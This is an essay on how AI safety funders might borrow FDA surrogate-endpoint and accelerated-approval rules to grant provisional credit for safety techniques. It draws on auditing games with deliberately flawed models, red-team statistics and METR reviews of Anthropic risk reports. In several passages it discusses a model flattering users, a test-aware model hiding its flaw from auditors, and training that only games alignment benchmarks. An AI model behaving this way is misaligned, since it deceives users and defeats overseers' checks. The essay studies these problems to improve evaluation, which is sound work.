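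When he wrote, Anthropic had only one high-quality model with a planted flaw for open-ended audits, and had used it both to tune the agents and to measure them. Building it had taken 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though he guessed that another would take 1.5 to 3. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, worried that planted flaws would be too unlike the ones he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often find the flaw just by questioning them, and Greenblatt doesn't expect questioning to work on the most dangerous future systems. Fabien Roger, also a researcher, thought that for most pairs of tool and flaw, the tool would find the flaw either almost always or almost never, so small improvements in an average score would mean little.

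In the FDA's terms, the agent's success rate looks like a candidate surrogate, or at best a reasonably likely one. To strengthen the case for it, Marks suggests testing the agents on released models whose flaws came to light only in use, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people. If the tools that do best on planted flaws also do best on the flaws found in use, the metric would have some of the evidence that regulators ask for.

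### What a well-validated marker is worth

A shortage of good metrics seems to discourage investment in drug development, whereas Ngo worries about having too many. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a 2015 study that compared investment in blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA relied on quick surrogates for 92 percent of approvals in blood cancers and 53 percent in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. Surrogates probably don't explain the whole gap, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in many other ways, but shorter trials very likely made some difference to investors.

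The Institute, a think tank, does not defend the markers that drug companies use now, and cites a 2024 review of 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published pooled analysis that linked a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong links. Weak old markers remain in use because of precedent, while better new ones take years to qualify. Researchers who wanted FDA to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials started in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025, although earlier trials had already collected all the data they needed.

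Even the Institute's example of a good marker, progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer, is out of date. Its link with overall survival weakened in newer trials, so a validated marker needs to be checked again when treatment changes.

Few people validate surrogates because they have little incentive to. The Institute for Progress points out that any company can use a surrogate once the FDA has qualified it, so no company wants to pay for the qualification, and that universities reward discovering a new marker more than validating an old one. The incentives in AI look similar. A team that publishes a new benchmark gets attention, while a company that paid to find out whether an existing benchmark predicts behaviour in real use would help its rivals as much as itself. Funders who want good proxy metrics will probably have to pay for validation themselves.

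Delay can also be harmful in AI safety. Patients go without a drug while FDA holds it back, whereas companies keep releasing models with an older safety technique, or none, while a funder withholds credit from a new one. If the new technique works, waiting for better evidence could therefore do considerable harm. But a technique that only appears to work might persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. The funder can't easily tell which mistake it is making. Among cancer drugs, three approvals produced about two thirds of the measured gain from early access. If safety techniques are similar, a few will account for most of the benefit of moving early.

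### What AI researchers have taken from drug testing

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons for testing AI from drugs, cars and aircraft: measure what happens in real use, keep revising the measurements, and build institutions to do the testing. It gives the example of a database where Americans report side effects of vaccines. Those reports helped reveal that Covid vaccines sometimes caused inflammation of the heart muscle, and health officials then changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

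The drug comparison is weaker because a drug has a stated use, while developers deliberately leave open what a general-purpose model is for. FDA can approve a drug for melanoma without deciding whether it works for lung cancer. A safety technique goes into a model that people will use for medical questions, programming and companionship, and a test in one of these settings may reveal little about the others.

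How much can better tests achieve without real users? Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to answer this with data from a randomised trial of chatbots as medical assistants. They started from the benchmark score and changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| A doctor writes a complete description of the case | 95% |
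| Patients write the description | 83% |
| Patients and the model have a conversation | 64% |
| Real users reach their own conclusion with the model's help | 34% |

The last figure was no better than people managed without a chatbot. A benchmark designer could have discovered the fall from 95 to 64 percent by using more realistic conversations. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answers, which no set of conversations records. The even split comes from one trial and may not hold elsewhere. But the distinction is useful for safety research, where a more realistic test can show what a model would do without showing how much harm would follow.

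Raman and colleagues recommend evaluation in stages, loosely modelled on the phases of a clinical trial. Developers would begin with a benchmark, then check its assumptions against a sample of real conversations. Because experiments with people are expensive, developers would run them only on the assumptions that matter most and that earlier research hasn't settled. This staged approach works in medicine because researchers can let a few hundred people use a mediocre chatbot under supervision without much risk.

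### Outcomes that nobody can wait for

The CAST investigators could count deaths because heart attack survivors were dying in both groups. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable and a run of tests without one is weak evidence of safety.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how weak. Suppose a model produces some harmful output either at rate *p* or at half that rate, and it gets through *n* independent prompts without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ at the lower one. For small *p*, the first divided by the second is roughly

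e^(−*np*/2)

A clean result shifts the odds tenfold towards the safer possibility only if the test uses about 4.6/*p* prompts. That is about 460 prompts for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 460,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520.

For common failures, Kaur considers a clean result on a list of that size to be good evidence, which can be stronger than a single observed failure. For very rare ones, Kaur argues that researchers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for a different kind of test.

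A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. Suppose a skilled team, free to use any method, could provoke the harmful behaviour in 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would then shift the odds ninefold towards safety (0.9 divided by 0.1). But if the team could also succeed with 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 divided by 0.1). A high success rate with dangerous models is therefore not enough to make the test informative.

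To learn the 90 percent figure, researchers need models they know are dangerous, and the deliberately flawed models in Marks's auditing games could serve this purpose. Since nobody can wait for the real outcome, this seems like the best available substitute. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, as Greenblatt feared. A model that recognises the test may also hide its flaw better than the practice models did, in which case Kaur's formula overstates the evidence from a clean result.

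A confirming study of this kind can show that a technique finds or removes planted flaws, and a funder can reasonably reward that result. Because the study can't show that the technique prevents a catastrophe, a funder who follows the FDA's rule on infeasible trials shouldn't give provisional credit for preventing one.

### Models that change within months

A cancer drug typically takes about three years to receive regular approval, and human biology doesn't change in that time. In the same period, an AI company will replace its models several times, so a three-year study of a safety technique could produce a clear result about a model that hardly anyone still uses.

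The new models may also differ in ways that matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Metrics also become less useful over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research had saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the tests can no longer distinguish them.

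This differs from medicine, but the difference is partly offset because AI experiments are also much quicker. A patient's cancer takes months to grow, while a research team can retrain a small model and test it within days. A deadline of a year or less for the confirming study would be realistic for many techniques. Keeping the result current afterwards is harder. FDA can leave a regular approval in place for decades, but credit for a safety technique should expire unless somebody repeats the test on newer models. Some techniques may well pass. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found still worked on somewhat larger models, though the gap between a test model and a company's best one is much larger.

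### Credit that nobody can revoke

The FDA can order a company to stop selling a drug, but nobody has that power over research credit. A published paper stays published, its authors keep the jobs it helped them get, and a company can keep using a technique after the funder has lost faith in it.

The difference is smaller in practice than it looks. Most drug companies gave up a failed approval when FDA asked, and a funder can get grantees to agree to similar terms in advance by writing the conditions into the grant and paying in instalments. The funder still can't control what other funders, journals and companies do, but it can publish its decision, which may influence them. Doctors largely stopped prescribing bevacizumab for breast cancer before FDA formally withdrew its approval for that use.

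A funder does need somebody competent to judge whether the technique has passed. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models and the claims companies make about them, has been doing this kind of work with Anthropic. In its August report, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

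METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. The claim rested partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

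So an outside judge repeatedly found that the company was probably right but hadn't shown it. That finding would sink a drug application, because the company has to prove that the drug works, but here it had no automatic consequence. The reasoning in the October review also affects how much credit a safety technique deserves. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its good record is hardly evidence for the technique used to train it, just as the good survival of CAST's placebo group was no evidence for the drugs.

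The terms of the reviews had weaknesses that a funder could avoid. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, although it did neither. The evaluators for a later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saw much more. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to tell readers about the removal, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to take the judgement largely on trust.

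Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field should try to do without this kind of trust. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to concentrate on verifying companies' claims. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check the evaluators too.

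That is a fair objection to an elaborate certification system. It applies less to a funder's judge, who has the narrower task of deciding whether a technique reduced a particular failure by the amount the team promised. Many safety techniques are also easier to publish than a company's internal research data, so there is less excuse for redactions.

### A rule for provisional credit

A funder could adapt the rules for accelerated approval into a rule for provisional credit, which means recognition or money given for a proxy result on condition that later evidence confirms it. This proposal is based on the medical rules and their failures, and doesn't describe any existing funder's policy. For example, a team might have a training method meant to stop a model from claiming it has searched the web when it hasn't. On the team's benchmark of several hundred tasks, the method cuts false claims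 by two thirds.

Before anyone looks at the score, the funder and the team write down the outcome that finally matters, which here is how often the model makes this false claim to real users, and the kinds of model and use it covers. A loosely chosen outcome can defeat the purpose of the exercise. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers liked the notes they wrote with an AI model's help, but got no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them. A funder who had named the workers' approval as the outcome would have counted this study as a success and paid for it.

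The FDA's three grades of surrogate endpoint (candidate, reasonably likely and validated) transfer quite well to AI safety metrics. Progress on a candidate metric, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction score, would justify funding only for further exploration. Progress on a reasonably likely metric could earn provisional credit. To reach that grade, a benchmark should at least have predicted the results of harder tests that nobody had trained against, for several techniques of the same kind. Progress on a validated metric could earn full credit without a further study, but hardly any AI safety metric would qualify as validated today. Each grade needs an expiry date, or the field, like drug regulation, will keep using old markers because they were accepted in the past.

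**Funders should have the confirming study paid for and under way first.** FDA has been able to require an early start since the 2022 reform law. A funder can go further by setting aside money for the study in the original grant and paying it directly to the testers, so that the team can't spend it on something else. The study counts as begun when the testers have the model, a written plan and some first results. For the false search claims, they could compare versions of the model with and without the new training in real conversations. For rarer failures, they may need deliberately flawed models. Marks estimates that each of these takes 1.5 to 3 months' work, so a funder could probably afford them.

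The check on a proxy milestone should have an independent judge and a set date, usually within a year because models change quickly. The judge should not depend on the team for money or future work, should see all the data, and should be able to publish without anyone's permission. Kaur recommends that evaluators register the type of harm, the rate they aim to detect and the criteria for a decision before they start. Registering these in advance protects the judge from pressure and the funder from excuses made after a bad result. The makers of bevacizumab and hydroxyprogesterone both explained afterward why the confirmatory trial had been the wrong one.

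**The agreement should fix in advance what ends or restores credit.** Suppose the team promises to halve false claims in real use. The agreement might make credit permanent for that generation of models if the whole confidence interval for the reduction lies above 25%, and end it otherwise. Credit would also end if the deadline passed without a result, whoever was to blame. The funder would then withhold the next instalment and publicly explain why. Some withdrawn drugs later proved useful at another dose or in other patients, so a team should be able to regain credit if it passes a new test and has either changed its technique or given a specific explanation of the failure.

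Letting credit lapse when a study is late will sometimes punish a good team for somebody else's delay. This is harsher than anything FDA does, but it seems justified because the consequences are milder. Patients may suffer if an effective drug is withdrawn over a missed deadline, whereas a research team can finish its study and reapply. The funder should still audit some techniques at random after their credit has become permanent.

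### A worked example

Suppose teams submit 100 techniques, of which 20 work. (These figures are invented.) The proxy metric passes 16 of the 20 that work and 24 of the 80 that don't. If a funder gave full credit to everything that passed, 40 percent of the credited techniques would work. That is twice the rate expected from choosing at random, but most of the credited techniques still wouldn't work.

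Now the funder adds a confirming test that passes 80 percent of good techniques and 10 percent of bad ones. Of the 16 good techniques with provisional credit, 12.8 pass, and of the 24 bad ones, 2.4 pass. The share of credited techniques that work is

12.8 / (12.8 + 2.4) = 84%

The result depends on whether the funder runs the tests. If it never runs half of them and the untested techniques keep their credit, 8 good and 12 bad techniques stay on the list. The tested half adds 6.4 good and 1.2 bad ones.

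| Policy | Good techniques with credit | Bad techniques with credit | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| All tested | 12.8 | 2.4 | 84% |
| Half tested, the rest keep credit | 14.4 | 13.2 | 52% |
| Half tested, the rest lose credit | 6.4 | 1.2 | 84% |

If half of the tests are missing, most of the improvement is lost. The funder can restore the 84 percent by ending credit for untested work, but then only 6.4 good techniques have credit instead of 12.8. A deadline therefore protects the list from bad techniques but doesn't make up for the missing tests, so the money for those studies has to be available from the start.

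The 52 percent figure assumes that tests go missing at random, but a team that privately doubts its technique has more reason to delay testing it. Suppose the 20 completed tests cover 12 of the 16 good techniques and only 8 of the 24 bad ones. If untested techniques keep their credit, the share of credited techniques that work falls to 45 percent, barely better than with the proxy alone.

A confirming test that resembles the proxy too closely can do as much damage as a missing one, because it will tend to make the same errors. If it passed half of the bad techniques that had already passed the proxy, 12.8 good and 12 bad techniques would keep their credit even with every test completed on time, and the share that work would again be about 52 percent. The same arithmetic applies when a regulator converts a drug's approval based on a second surrogate.

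The example also shows why a team that fails shouldn't automatically get a retest. The confirming test wrongly rejects 3.2 good techniques, but it also rejects 21.6 bad ones. If all of them took another equivalent test, 2.6 good and 2.2 bad techniques would pass, and the share of working techniques on the whole list would drop from 84 to 77 percent. Asking for a changed technique or a specific explanation before a retest should keep out some of the teams only hoping for better luck.

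A funder won't know any of these rates when it starts, and the result is sensitive to them. If only 5 of the 100 techniques worked, just 53 percent of the techniques that passed the same proxy and confirming test would work. The rate at which bad techniques pass is the easiest to measure, because the funder can secretly include sham techniques, such as retraining a model on irrelevant data, and count how many the testers approve.
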